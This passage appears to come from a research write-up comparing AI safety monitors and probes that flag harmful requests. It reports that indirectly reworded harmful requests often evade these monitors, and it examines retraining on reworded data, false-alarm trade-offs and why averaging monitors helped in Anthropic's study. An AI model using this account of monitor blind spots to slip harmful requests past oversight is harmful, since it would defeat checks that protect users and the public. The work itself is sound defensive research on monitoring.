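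Karne suspected that monitors treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, and tested this inside Qwen3Guard. Karne computed the average difference between the model's activations on blunt and indirect requests, then added it to the activations on indirect requests without changing their text. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A difference computed from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence about one monitor, though other information in the activations may also matter.

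If wording is the problem, training on several versions of each request should help. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the rest, which included 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered. Karne reset each retrained monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the WildChat calibration set. The last three columns show false alarms on separate harmless messages, including the XSTest prompts that contain alarming words.

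| Training data | Detection, answered requests | False alarms, original wording | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three versions | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three versions | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
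| The same, with alarming harmless requests and a penalty | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When only the harmful training examples had indirect wording, the monitor learned to flag indirect wording itself. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions removed most of those false alarms and kept most of the detection. The last row adds harmless requests that contain alarming words, and a penalty for moving the scores of harmless messages away from the original monitor's scores. This halved the false alarms on XSTest, but they were still 12 times as common as before retraining.

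Adding ordinary hard negatives to the training data reduced detection. When Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench to the data in the second row, detection of answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. Many OR-Bench prompts are indirectly worded and close to a harmful subject, so the monitor apparently learned to treat such wording as safe. Adding the same prompts to the data in the fourth row left detection of answered requests high but cut average detection on 24 other collections of harmful prompts from 55% to 44%.

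Part of the improvement in the last row could come from tolerating more false alarms on alarming words. In Karne's results at a stricter threshold, which flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the monitor from the last row raised no false alarms on XSTest and still detected 60% of the answered requests, compared with 24% for the original monitor at its 1% threshold. But at the stricter threshold, its average detection on the 24 other collections was only 21%, compared with the original monitor's 44%. Retraining therefore clearly helped with the kind of rewording it covered, but at equally low false-alarm rates on alarming words, it made the monitor worse at much else. The test requests also came from the same rewriting process as the training data, so the improvement would probably be smaller on real traffic.

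### Why combining monitors helped Anthropic more

Karne found that combining monitors helped little, whereas Cunningham and colleagues caught far more attacks by averaging a probe with a text-based classifier. Both set the combined false-alarm rate on WildChat, Karne at 1% and Cunningham and colleagues at 0.1%.

Most of Karne's combinations raised an alarm if either monitor did. When each monitor's threshold was set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, but its combined false-alarm rate was 1.8%. With stricter thresholds that brought the combined rate down to 1%, the best pair missed 163 requests, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. All seven monitors together missed 184.

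Karne attributes this to shared blind spots, and 15 of the 21 possible pairs did miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. The overlap explains only part of the result, because even if the best pair's misses had been unrelated, the pair would still have missed about 149 requests, barely fewer than the best single monitor. The stricter thresholds had a larger effect. WildGuard alone, for instance, missed 177 requests at a 1% false-alarm rate and 221 at 0.5%.

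Averaging did better in some cases. Karne reports that only one averaged pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, beat the best single monitor, missing 133 requests. That is a demanding standard for a pair of weaker monitors, but in seven of the 21 pairs, averaging had 3% to 13% fewer misses than the better monitor in the pair. In those seven, the two monitors' separate misses differed by at most 25 requests. In the other 14, they differed by more than 50, and averaging never helped. Similar strength seems to matter, which fits Anthropic's result, where the probe was almost as good as the text-based classifier.

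Similar strength can't explain the whole difference, since even Karne's successful pairs improved only modestly. The averaging method may also contribute. Karne averaged each request's rank (the share of harmless messages that score below it), while Anthropic averaged logits (log-odds). Suppose one monitor scores a request above every harmless message and the other scores it above only 80% of them. Its average rank is 90%, lower than a request that both monitors rank at 95%. With log-odds, a very high score from the first monitor could outweigh the lower score from the second. Nobody has yet rerun Karne's pairs with log-odds to see how much this matters.

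Training data could either increase or reduce the benefit of averaging. Anthropic trained its probe and text-based classifiers on largely the same exchanges, which should make their mistakes more alike and averaging less useful. But all of those exchanges concerned the harms that the monitors had to detect. Karne's probes learned from 3,000 general-purpose prompts, and the text-based monitors came from several developers. The retraining results show that suitable examples can greatly improve a single monitor. Karne did not combine the retrained monitors, so it's unknown whether the pairs would have improved too.

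The two studies also cover different subjects. Anthropic tested only requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Karne's set ranged from fraud to hate speech but left out 29 requests, mostly biological, that the rewriting model refused to reword. The gap between refused and answered requests appeared in every category that Karne examined, which is weak evidence that subject matter is not the main explanation.

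Access to the answer is probably more important. All of Karne's monitors read only the request. Anthropic's also read the answer, and an alarm at any point in it counted as a block. An indirect request can lead to an answer that spells out the harmful information, which gives both monitors much clearer evidence. Refusals can't account for Anthropic's better result, because Cunningham and colleagues filtered them out when judging which attacks had succeeded. A direct test would be to give Karne's monitors the answers as well as the requests, then combine the monitors again at the same 1% false-alarm rate.
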